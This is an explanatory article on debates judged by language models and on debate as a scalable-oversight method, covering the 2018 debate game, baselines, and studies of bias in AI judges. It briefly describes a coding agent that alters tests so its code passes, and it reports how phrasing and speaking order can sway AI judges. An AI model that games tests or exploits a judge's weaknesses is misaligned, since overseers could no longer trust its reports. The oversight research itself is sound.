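# Debates judged by AI models, and debate as a method for overseeing AI

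## The debate game and who can fill its roles

AI models take part in debates in two ways. In an AI-judged human debate, people argue against each other and a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, decides who won. In an oversight debate, which is meant to help make AI safer, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model. Researchers then use the judge's decision to supervise or train the systems.

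Researchers call that problem scalable oversight, which means finding methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Developers train models partly on people's judgments of their answers, which works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. That can be hard with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little human involvement. A single attempt at a task can reach millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's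 grades train another). During that attempt, the agent may have altered the tests meant to check its code. The user receives a program and a message that all tests passed, and would need days of reading to find out whether to trust that message.

### The rules of the 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the supervisor a second expert who profits from exposing the mistakes of the other. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. The simplest version of their game has two AI agents, a human judge and five steps:

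1. Both agents receive a question, q.
2. Each agent states an answer, a₀ or a₁. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, s₀, s₁ and so on, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favor the agent who said the most useful true thing.
5. Each agent tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

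The last step makes the game zero-sum, so one side's gain equals the other's loss. If the judge picks the first agent with probability p, that agent scores p and its opponent scores 1 − p. These scores add up to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the total zero without changing the incentives. An agent therefore gains nothing by letting an opponent's mistake pass.

Irving and his co-authors intended the game for training through self-play, in which a model learns by competing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go and chess programs had done. As one copy improves, the other faces a harder opponent. After training, the user can skip the debate and simply ask a question and take the answer from step 2. The hope is that a model that has learned to give answers that hold up under an opponent's criticism will keep doing so without a debate.

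In the paper's example, two agents debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who can compare two destinations may well prefer Bali because it is warmer, and if the debate stopped there, Bob would win. Even this two-move version puts pressure on Alice to open with the best destination she can find, because Bob will beat any lesser one. In the longer version, Alice replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge may have overlooked something. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and equally sure of Alaska after Alice's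 reply, not knowing about the expedited service.

Neither agent in this debate brings up Bali's beaches or the pleasant Alaskan summer, because optimal play follows a single line of argument, and an agent who switches to another line admits defeat. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should have lost, since Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but it keeps debates short. All the points and counterpoints that bear on a question form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and the two agents trace one path through it. If both chose their strongest move at every step, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur Go player can count the final score of a game between two professionals and learn which of them is probably better.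 In an idealized mathematical version of debate, a judge can settle far harder questions this way than it could check alone.

### The central claim

Debate depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the three authors hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. They present the hypothesis as an empirical matter that may hold in one setting and fail in another.

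Their early evidence came from an informal game at OpenAI in which two people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, but each player could reveal one pixel. Suppose it showed a cat and the honest player said that a certain small rectangle held the cat's green eye. The liar, arguing for a dog, might call it a blade of grass, but then had to explain why there was no green above or below it. The honest player usually won. According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because a detailed lie is hard to construct.

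A computer version of the game used handwritten digits, with an image classifier as judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When an honest program and a lying one each declared a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. It won on only 74.4% when the liar did not have to declare a digit.

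These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from games in which an image determines the right answer and every revealed pixel is accurate. Most questions worth supervising offer no evidence this reliable. Irving and colleagues themselves worried that a judge might keep a false belief whatever the opponent said, or might fail to follow the argument at all.

### Two baselines

Suppose judges reach the right answer in 80% of debates. Whether debate helped them depends on how often they would have been right without it, and experimenters have settled on two comparisons to test this.

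One is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer before the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They gave their consultant the correct answer to defend half of the time and a wrong one the other half, and let the judge ask questions. They also doubled the consultant's length limits, so that a round of consultancy contained as much argument as a round of debate. The design imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings, in which raters cannot tell true from false and so reward whatever sounds true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

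The other comparison is the direct-answer baseline, the judge's accuracy when it answers the question without a debate. It accounts for what the judge already knew. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that a human judge may happen to know the answer, and an AI judge's training data may have included it, so a correct verdict after a debate may not be due to the debate. They therefore asked the same judges for an answer before and after the debate.

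An experiment needs both baselines because each can mislead when used alone. Consultancy gives the judge expert help without an opponent, so comparing debate with it isolates what the opponent adds. But consultancy is easy to beat, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right exactly half the time. Comparing debate with the direct-answer baseline shows whether the debaters help the judge, but not whether an improvement came from the opposing arguments or merely from hearing a stronger model.

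Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, show that the measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. At Google DeepMind, they tested debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine sets of questions, with language models (LLMs) in every role. Debate beat consultancy throughout. Most judges also did better with debate than with direct answering when there was an information gap, meaning that the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. When everyone saw the same material and the debaters had only a capability gap in their favor, because they reasoned better or knew more, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering. One model that judged debates between copies of itself, on text questions with no hidden article, did worse than when it answered directly.

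Consultancy is weak partly because it forces the adviser to defend answers it would not have given. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own solution. The judge still reached better verdicts with debate in three of the five model pairings, so assigned answers do not fully explain debate's advantage over consultancy.

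### Four arrangements

Both the debaters and the judge can be people or AI models. All four combinations exist, and the game has the same five steps in each.

In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, people served as both debaters and judges. Skilled people stood in for future AI systems. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story and argued over a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from the story. The experimenters knew the correct answer, or ground truth, and compared the verdicts with it to measure how well the method worked.

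On debate.club, a website for competitive debating, people argue and an AI model can judge. According to the site's *AI Adjudicators*, the model can act as chair, running the debate and producing the result, or as a "wing", evaluating the debate alongside human adjudicators. Software transcribes the speeches, and the model then evaluates the transcript. Each speaker receives a score from 50 to 100, which determines the teams' ranking, and four smaller scores for coaching. The economist Robin Hanson proposes a similar arrangement for policy disputes in *LLM-judged policy debates*, published on Overcoming Bias.

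Carro and colleagues kept human judges but replaced the debaters with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. The copies argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges had no expertise in the subject. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with their earlier beliefs to test whether a debate can correct a mistaken belief.

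With AI models in both roles, the verdict can be used to train them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, one model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who attacks the solution. A smaller model votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25, and the model learns from both. This kept the judge reliable for longer than training without an opponent did. Unlike in the 2018 rules, Bob offers no answer of his own. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

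| Debaters | Judge | Instance | Use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Person | Michael and colleagues | Measuring whether debate helps a judge find a known answer |
| People | AI model | debate.club | Deciding the round and ranking the teams |
| AI models | Person | Carro and colleagues | Measuring whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs |
| AI models | AI model | Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Rewarding the debaters during training |

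The debate.club verdict is the only one with no correct answer to check it against. debate.club's *How the AI Evaluation Works* defines the speaker score as a measure of persuasiveness to an imagined "Ordinary Intelligent Voter", who has broad general knowledge and no prior allegiance. An unsupported assertion earns little from this voter even if it is true. The three research projects all have correct answers, although Kenton and his co-authors withheld them from debate training and used them only to check the results.

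### Discussions that end in a vote

Some research on "multi-agent debate" concerns a different procedure. As *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it, several models each answer a question and give their reasoning. Each model then reads the others' responses and revises its own, for a set number of rounds, and the majority answer is chosen. There is no outside judge and no reward for beating an opponent. Elasky and colleagues call debate with a judge "judge-mediated debate" to distinguish it from this procedure.

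In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared discussion among five copies of a model with a majority vote among the same copies before any discussion. With one small model, a single copy scored 72% on average across seven benchmarks, the best form of discussion 74%, and the vote 77%. They also proved that, for idealized agents who update by counting their peers' answers, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays constant from round to round. These results are a serious objection to using discussion to make models more accurate, but they are weak evidence about oversight debate, which tests whether a weaker outsider can use the arguments to pick the right side. The judge in such a debate has to rely on the content of the arguments, which the idealized agents ignore.

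Even among the four arrangements that have a judge, results from one may not hold for another. Carro and colleagues had people and weaker language models judge debates by the same AI model, so that only the judge differed. The people moved toward the truth, but in most settings the models showed no comparable gain. An AI-judged human debate also has different debaters from a typical oversight debate, and often there is no correct answer to find.

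## How models judge debates between people, and how well

Designs for using a language model to judge debates between people differ in what text the model reads, what question it answers, and how it reaches an answer. In Robin Hanson's proposal, the model revises its own assessment of a policy as the debaters argue. The system on debate.club ranks teams as a tournament panel would. Debatrix, a research system from 2024, writes notes on each speech in turn and then names a winner.

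### From speeches to a verdict

Hanson begins with a complaint about how policy arguments go. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he writes that the conventional view of a policy often conflicts with details that experts in the field know, and that people tend to accuse an expert who points this out of political bias. A language model usually gives the conventional view when someone simply asks for its opinion. But it also knows most of the conflicting details, and Hanson thinks that a debate can force it to take them into account. The procedure runs as follows:

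1. The organizers choose a policy claim, two people who agree to debate it, and a model to judge.
2. All three share an opening position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
3. Each debater submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources. They might have a day to write it.
4. The model replies with an analysis of both submissions and a revised position.
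5. The debaters and the model repeat this exchange twice more, and the debaters now update their positions too. The model's last position is the verdict.

Suppose the claim is that a city should charge for all street parking. The model might first rate the claim at 40, raise that to 65 after one debater cites traffic studies, and lower it to 55 after the other points out that they cover only large cities. The final rating of 55 is the model's verdict on the parking claim, and anyone can read its replies to see which evidence changed the rating.

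Hanson expects three cycles to be enough because the debaters only have to point the model to standard results. This assumes that the model already knows most of what they will cite. He also suggests training the model beforehand in a framework that all participants accept, such as economic efficiency, so that the debaters don't have to argue about it every time. He presents this as a draft and reports no trial results.

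The AI adjudicator on debate.club judges debates in the British Parliamentary format, in which four teams of two compete, two on each side of the motion, and each team tries to beat the other three. A language model first condenses the transcript into a neutral record of what each speaker did, identifying the speakers only by their roles. A statistical model, whose weights come from real tournament results, then uses the record to rank the teams. The language model uses the same record to score the speakers and write each of them about 500 words of feedback. The software adjusts the scores so that a higher-ranked team always has a higher total. Finally, the system gives ratings from 1 to 5 for evidence, clarity, strategy and engagement with the other teams.

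These ratings are only for coaching. They compare a speaker's skills with what the site expects at that speaker's level, so a 3 for clarity means something different for a speaker who scored 84 than for one who scored 75. There are no human scores to check them against, because tournaments record only the overall speaker score. The AI's ranking and speaker scores become official when it chairs the debate. As a wing, it contributes only the feedback and the four ratings, and the human chair decides the result. Voice and delivery do not count in either case.

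In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) designed a system to handle long debates. The championship debates they collected averaged about 15,000 tokens, close to the limit of what the version of ChatGPT they used could take in at once. The model therefore analyzes one speech at a time, saving its notes and reading each new speech together with its notes on the earlier ones. It makes separate passes for the arguments, the sources, the language and, in championship debates, how well the speakers answered one another. It then turns the notes from each pass into an analysis of the whole debate, merges these analyses and names a winner.

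| Procedure | What the model reads | What happens before the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's proposal | The debaters' written analyses | The model publishes an opening position and revises it twice | A position on the policy claim |
| debate.club | A transcript of the speeches | The model writes a neutral record, which a statistical model scores | A ranking of four teams |
| Debatrix | One speech at a time, with notes on earlier ones | The model analyzes each speech by each criterion | The winning side or team |

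### Who argued better, and which claim is true

debate.club and Debatrix produce a verdict on the debating, while Hanson wants a verdict on the policy. It is easy to mistake one for the other, because in both cases people will say that the AI decided the debate. Rules for human judges keep them apart. NCFCA (2025), an American Christian debate league, instructs judges to go by what the debaters said and to put aside their own beliefs about the topic. The league assigns the sides, and debaters argue both of them over the course of a tournament. A good debater may therefore win in the morning by supporting a motion and in the afternoon by opposing it. Both decisions can be right about the debating, but they cannot both be right about the motion.

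The two verdicts also require different judges. The debate.club model has to estimate the reactions of an imaginary voter who has no specialist knowledge and never supplies a missing step in an argument. If a debater misreports a medical trial in a way that only a doctor would notice, and no opponent objects, the voter may well accept the claim. Hanson's judge is supposed to use everything it knows, so it ought to correct the error even if the opponent missed it.

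A model's agreement with human judges does not show that its verdicts are true, because the human judges were asked about persuasion and have weaknesses of their own. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, and manipulative phrasing moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it. A model that matched those verdicts perfectly would repeat the error. Testing whether a judge's verdicts are true requires questions with known answers.

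### Predicting the winner

An early study, *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge 1,500 written debates from debate.org, a website whose audience voted on the winner. OpenAI has long since replaced both models. GPT-3.5 agreed with the vote in 82% of the debates and GPT-4 in 86%. Two of the researchers judged 75 debates themselves and agreed with the vote less often, in 77% and 79% of them.

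This doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. The researchers kept only debates that one side won by more than two votes, which excluded the closest ones. The human test also covered just 75 debates, so a gap of seven to nine points may be chance. A rule that always picked the side that spoke last was right 68% of the time. If audiences favored the last speaker, a model with the same bias would be more accurate because of it.

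GPT-3.5 tended to favor the side that spoke last. Liu and colleagues (2024) assembled another 1,300 debates in which each side closed equally often and won equally often. GPT-3.5 chose the supporters of the motion in 61% of the debates that they closed, but in only 33% of those that their opponents closed. Its accuracy also depended on the wording of the question, falling from 82% to 72% when the researchers labeled the sides "1" and "-1" instead of "A" and "B". When they asked it to name the loser instead of the winner, it was right only 38% of the time, which is below chance. GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points with the same switch from winner to loser. GPT-3.5 also favored whichever side the question mentioned second.

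An organizer can cancel some of these effects by asking the model the same question several times with the labels and their order swapped. However, GPT-3.5 still favored the supporters of the motion after the researchers shuffled both. Speaking order is harder to correct for because one side has to speak last.

Liang and colleagues ran into the same problem with better debaters. They transcribed 22 debates from the knockout rounds of major university championships and had each system judge every debate three times. When GPT-4 read a whole debate at once, it chose one of the two teams in the later-speaking half as the winner in all 66 trials, and the last team to speak in 56 of them. The researchers suspect that the last speakers seem more convincing because they can refute everyone else without being refuted themselves.

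GPT-4 named a winning team 35% of the time, and Debatrix, running on the weaker ChatGPT, did so 52% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 43% of the time, because two teams went through to the next round in 16 of the 22 debates and naming either counted as correct. Always naming the team that opened for the opposition would have been right 73% of the time. The sample is too small to conclude much from that pattern or to establish that Debatrix can judge championship debates.

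It is also unclear how much the note-taking improved the model's judgment. A variant that reread the earlier speeches instead of its notes ran out of space in a third of the trials, but it was right in 55% of those it finished. Much of Debatrix's advantage may have come from getting to the end of the debate, and newer models can read far longer texts. On 100 shorter debates from the website DebateArt, where running out of space was not an issue, the improvement over GPT-4 was modest. Debatrix had an error of 42, compared with 45 to 47 for GPT-4. A judge who called every debate a tie would have had an error of 48.

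debate.club's rating for engagement addresses the last-speaker problem directly. A point that survives counts as a real win only if an opponent spoke later and could have answered it. However, that rating has no effect on the result, and the ranking depends instead on weights learned from tournaments. If human panels favor late speakers, the system may have learned to do so too. The site built its standard for the ratings on 62 preliminary rounds from 13 international tournaments, but its guide gives no figure for how often the AI's ranking matches a human panel's.

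### Scoring speeches and arguments

Comparing only the winners that judges pick is a crude test, since a judge can pick the right team for bad reasons. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could rate single speeches. They used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, averaging about 600 words, from a collection that earlier researchers had built to evaluate Project Debater, IBM's system for debating against people. Human experts had given 152 of the speeches, and computer programs had produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and Sternlicht and colleagues asked 23 models the same question.

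They measured agreement between models and people in two ways. First, they took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and calculated how much more the new pair agreed than chance would produce. The best models did as well as a human rater, and a few, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, did better. Second, they compared each model's ranking of all the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Larger models generally came closer to the human ranking, although o3, one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, did not do especially well. Most of the larger models did slightly better when asked to justify their scores.

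The first of these measures is fair to people because it compares both the model and the person it replaces with individual raters. Studies often compare a model with the pooled rating of several people, which is steadier than any one person's rating and so easier to match. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined this problem on three benchmarks, none of them about debates, including one on summaries of computer code. Models often appeared to match or beat people, but people did better overall when both were compared in the same way.

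Even models that ranked the speeches much as people did tended to give lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The difference would matter if a tournament averaged the scores of human and AI judges, or if speakers used the scores to measure their progress, but not in a contest that only needs a ranking.

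The judges gave much higher scores to recent AI writing. When GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote new speeches on the topics, five strong models from four developers rated them above those of the human experts. The speeches may have been better, and the low scores for GPT-2 are evidence that models don't favor all machine-written text. Still, a debater who reads out a speech by a recent model may have an advantage before an AI judge, particularly one that cannot hear the delivery.

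The same preference complicates tests of AI debaters. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) reports that a judge running on Google's Gemini ruled for an AI system in 17 of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases. The researchers also collected decisions on the same transcripts from Claude and GPT-4.1. Comparing them can show whether the result depended on Gemini, but not whether a human panel would have agreed.

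Nobody answers a single speech, so it leaves out much of what makes debates hard to judge. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, studied full exchanges and found much weaker agreement. They collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and an AI model and 13 between AI models, on topics from whether cats are better than dogs to whether Britain should legalize cannabis. Five professional annotators, who didn't know that some of the debaters were AI, picked out the arguments, scored them and chose a winner or a draw. Four models then did the same tasks.

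On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the annotators' agreement with one another about the arguments was 0.86. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and no model averaged more than 0.3. The models also contradicted themselves more often. The annotators picked the side they had given more points as the winner in 73% of cases, compared with 55% for the models on average and 35% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. People called 24% of the debates a draw, while GPT-4o did so in 2% and two other models never did.

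On average, the models also picked the second player as the winner in 62% of the debates, while the annotators did so in 37%. When a person debated an AI, the AI was the second player. De Wynter and Yuan interpret the models' figure as a preference for AI debaters, but a preference for whoever comes second, which GPT-3.5 showed, would produce the same result.

They conclude that the models do not understand the debates. The contradictory scores are better evidence for this than the disagreements about who won, because the human annotators disagreed about that too. Their agreement was only 0.41, so even a perfect judge could not have matched all of them. None of the debates was between two people, and stronger models have since replaced all four judges.

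*DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) tested frontier models as judges of individual turns in debates, using criteria from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of good conversation. The models often agreed strongly with one another, partly because some came from the same family and had similar training data. But estimates of accuracy based on that consensus did not reliably match the official scores. The gap was largest for Grice's criterion of quality, that speakers should say only what they believe to be true and have evidence for. Models that agree with one another, such as those on an AI jury, may therefore all be making the same mistake.

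### Motions about values

Many motions, such as whether prisoners should be allowed to vote, have no answer that an expert could look up. A judge can still decide who argued better by checking who answered the other side's main points and who left claims unsupported. But to decide whether prisoners should vote, the judge also has to weigh punishment against political equality, and the speeches alone may not be enough to determine how much weight each deserves.

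Models often give neutral answers when people ask them directly about divisive questions, but they take sides much more often when they judge debates on those questions. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on about 900 questions without a consensus, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Each model first answered directly, with a neutral answer as one of its options. Then two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy could choose a winner or declare a tie.

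On controversial questions, the share of neutral results was 35 to 75 percentage points lower after a debate than in direct answers, depending on the model. It was 79 to 96 points lower when the judge instead compared two short answers, one for each side. On ambiguous questions about language, however, two of the models gave more neutral results after a debate than before.

How often debates ended in a tie depended much more on the judge than on the debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates regardless of which model did the arguing, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%. Radharapu and colleagues infer that judges keep their initial stance whoever debates, but these figures do not show whether a judge favored the same side each time.

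When the models took a side, they often relied on standards the other side might reject. In moral dilemmas, they tended to favor saving more lives. They usually answered no to scientific questions with mixed evidence. They relied on constitutional precedent when judging whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens. Someone who thinks the precedent is wrong has little reason to accept a verdict based on it.

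Hanson's idea of agreeing on a framework in advance would help with this. The verdict would then be conditional, for example that a policy is good if the standard is economic efficiency. An agreed framework might also make the judge more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models change their criteria from one comparison to the next, even when the question stays the same. Having the model write down its criteria once per question and use them for every pair of answers substantially reduced the problem. But Hanson's idea only works if the debaters can agree on a framework, and in debates about values they often disagree about the framework itself.

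### Manipulation and political bias

Readers of Hanson's post raised two objections. One reader thought that language models were too easy to manipulate, so debates would become "a game of magic phrases" and bore human spectators. There is some evidence for this. GPT-3.5's sensitivity to labels shows that words irrelevant to the arguments can change a verdict, although researchers rather than debaters chose those words. Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side's speeches in their detective-story debates, adding such things as jargon, fallacies and padding, and tested the results on six models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away from it, which left 64 debates. Phrasing can therefore sway models, but because the researchers rewrote the attempts that failed, we can't infer from this count how often an ordinary debater would succeed.

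Hanson's format offers some protection, because an opponent has two more chances to expose a trick after the first exchange. The model must also publish an analysis with each new position, so spectators may notice if its view shifts for no good reason. debate.club's neutral record should also remove some of the rhetoric before scoring. However, a language model writes that record after reading the whole transcript, so a phrase that misleads it could still affect the ranking. Using a human judge instead might not help, since the people in the detective-story experiment were also misled by the phrasing.

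The reader also objected to Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse a language model of political bias than to accuse an expert. The reader replied that all sides already accuse models of bias, and that nobody can refute the charge because spectators cannot trace how a model reaches its decision. The reader added that models pick up biases from the internet text used in training and from their developers' filters.

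Hanson's claim was only about whether people accuse models of bias, not whether models are biased. On actual bias, the results from Radharapu and colleagues partly support the reader. A model that sounds balanced in conversation may still take sides on political questions when it has to judge, so its neutral tone is no reason to trust its verdicts. But the fall in neutral verdicts does not establish that the models consistently favored the left or the right.

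People may also suspect whoever runs an AI judge of bias. In spring 2026 the businessman Aron D'Souza launched Objection AI, which he called a "private AI tribunal" for disputed claims in the media. Its backers included the investor Peter Thiel. According to Parmar (2026), in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, its cases included whether the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted ivermectin as a cure for Covid-19 and whether Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal, as Senator Bernie Sanders had said. A judge could check the first claim mostly against recordings, but the second also depends on how to apply the law of war to contested facts. Parmar described the site as partly a fact-checker for right-wing culture-war issues, which is a criticism of its choice of cases rather than of the model's reasoning. The site went offline in late May. D'Souza said that customers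 had asked for more complex investigations and that his team was rebuilding it.

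## What the debaters are rewarded for

Competitive debaters and the agents in the 2018 game both have to persuade a judge, but the rules for winning differ. Irving and colleagues listed two of the differences. Their agents choose which answer to defend, and an agent can win by exposing a single flaw in its opponent's argument, even if it doesn't address the rest.

### Choosing a side

Competitive debaters rarely get to pick the side they believe in. Under the World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), teams learn the motion and their positions from a draw 15 minutes before the round. In American high schools, the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025) requires contestants in the main formats to argue both sides. One format, Public Forum, begins with a coin toss. The winner picks either a side or a speaking position,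 and the loser makes the other choice.

Assigning sides is fair, since some motions are easier to defend than others, and it guarantees that the teams disagree. But when a motion has a right answer, one team has to defend the wrong answer to win.

In the 2018 game, neither agent has to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong. If both think Alaska is the best place for a vacation, both can say so and compete to tell the judge the most useful true fact about it. Irving and his co-authors didn't want to train agents explicitly to deceive, and they hadn't defined in advance what would count as fooling a judge.

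A debater's reward depends on the judge's decision, not on the truth, so honesty is the better strategy only if lies are harder to defend than to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives a precise standard for success in a version of debate where one AI answers questions and another disputes the answers. A set of rules works if every equilibrium of the game leads the first AI to answer almost all questions correctly. The standard has to cover every equilibrium because training could settle into any of them, including any built on false answers.

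### Points left unanswered

Irving and colleagues wrote that competitive debaters are at a disadvantage if they don't answer every argument their opponent makes. They cited *Debatable* (2016), a Radiolab documentary in which Scott Harris, the director of debate at the University of Kansas, explains how this changed American policy debate. One team presented eight arguments and the other answered only six, so the judge ruled against the second team because of the two it missed. The next time, that team talked faster. Its opponents moved to ten arguments, and debaters eventually came to read their speeches so fast that outsiders can barely follow them.

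The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) has a milder rule. It tells judges that the number of arguments doesn't matter in itself, and it lets teams ignore a claim that is both implausible and marginal. But an unanswered argument still counts for as much as it did when the speaker made it, so a team that ignores an important one often loses the round.

In the 2018 game, Bob can win by refuting one of Alice's points. This lets a short debate stand for a large tree of arguments. Suppose that Alice's answer depends on five claims, each of those depends on five more, and each of those on another five. That makes 155 claims, far too many for the judge to check. Bob disputes one of the top five. Alice defends it with the five claims beneath it, and Bob disputes one of those. His third choice is a single claim at the bottom, which the judge can check.

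If all 155 claims are true, Bob loses whichever path he takes. If his opponent's answer depends on a false claim at the bottom, Bob can lead the judge straight to it, provided he knows where it is.

This works only if Alice loses the whole debate when the disputed claim fails. If she could reply that her other four main claims were enough, the judge would have to work out how much those supported her case, which could mean examining the rest of the tree. The rule also removes the reason to talk fast, because every extra argument gives the opponent another claim to attack.

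Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find it unnatural to rule against a debater for one misleading point. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker point was misleading, the judge may still believe the powerful one. They thought judges might need explicit instructions to rule against Bob.

### Scoring five points

Suppose a speaker argues that a city should build a tram line, and makes five points:

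1. The buses on the route are full.
2. The city already owns the land.
3. Trams are quieter than buses.
4. Trams cost less to run per passenger.
5. A tram in a neighboring city cut car traffic by 30%.

The first four points are sound, but the fifth is wrong because traffic in the neighboring city fell by 3%. The opponent has time for one reply and uses it to give the correct figure. To keep the scoring simple, we assume all five points are equally important and the opponent makes no case of their own.

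| | Competitive debate | The 2018 game |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound points, unanswered | Four points for the speaker | Do not save the speaker |
| One false point, refuted | Worth nothing | Costs the speaker the debate |
| Winner | The speaker | The opponent |

Which verdict is more useful depends on how the points fit together. Each point about the tram is a separate reason to build it, and the four sound ones may be enough, so the opponent's win in the 2018 game doesn't show that the tram is a bad idea. The opponent may even support it, since both agents can defend the same answer. Irving and colleagues would let the judge punish a misleading statement even if that left the original question unanswered. But if the five points were steps in a mathematical proof, one false step would make the proof invalid, and the competitive scoring would still reward it.

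When an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, the three authors suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point. If the speaker had called the traffic figure a rough estimate from one news report, the opponent would have had to show that even this was overconfident. The authors wanted experiments before relying on this approach, because people often find arguments about probability hard to judge. An agent trained under the 2018 rules might also learn to leave out the fifth point, which adds little and could lose the debate.

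High school debate has its own rule under which one point decides the round. Under the National Speech & Debate Association's rules, a debater can formally accuse an opponent of altering a quotation to change its conclusion, citing evidence that doesn't exist, or skipping parts of a text they claimed to have read. The judge stops the round, examines the evidence, and gives the loss to the accused team if the accusation is correct, or to the accusers if it isn't. The rule covers only the handling of sources, so if a debater accurately quotes a bad study, the opponent has to rebut it like any other argument.

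### Matched opponents

Uneven rounds are acceptable in a tournament, which is meant to find the better debaters, but they are a problem in an oversight debate, where the judge uses the result as evidence about the answer. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may win with lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted the debaters to be about equally strong, which is easy to arrange with self-play because the same model plays both sides.

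The order of speaking may give one of two equally strong debaters an advantage. In the six-pixel version of the digit game, when the liar did not have to declare a digit in advance, the honest program won 81.5% of the time if the liar moved first and 67.4% if the honest program did. Requiring the liar to declare a digit reduced this gap to three percentage points. The paper suggests having the debaters speak simultaneously, or debate twice with the order reversed. A judge who gives numerical scores could also add a few points for the disadvantaged side, as is done for the second player in Go.

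WUDC's remedy is instead to forbid the last speaker from introducing new arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters were language models, judges were about equally accurate whether the debaters took turns or spoke simultaneously.

### Why one side has to lose

Matching the debaters helps only if Bob has a reason to expose Alice. Irving and colleagues concluded that rewarding both agents whenever both are honest would probably make matters worse, even though training AI systems to be as convincing as possible sounds like training them to deceive. They had no definition of honesty to build in, so in practice the reward would depend on whether the agents seemed honest to the judge.

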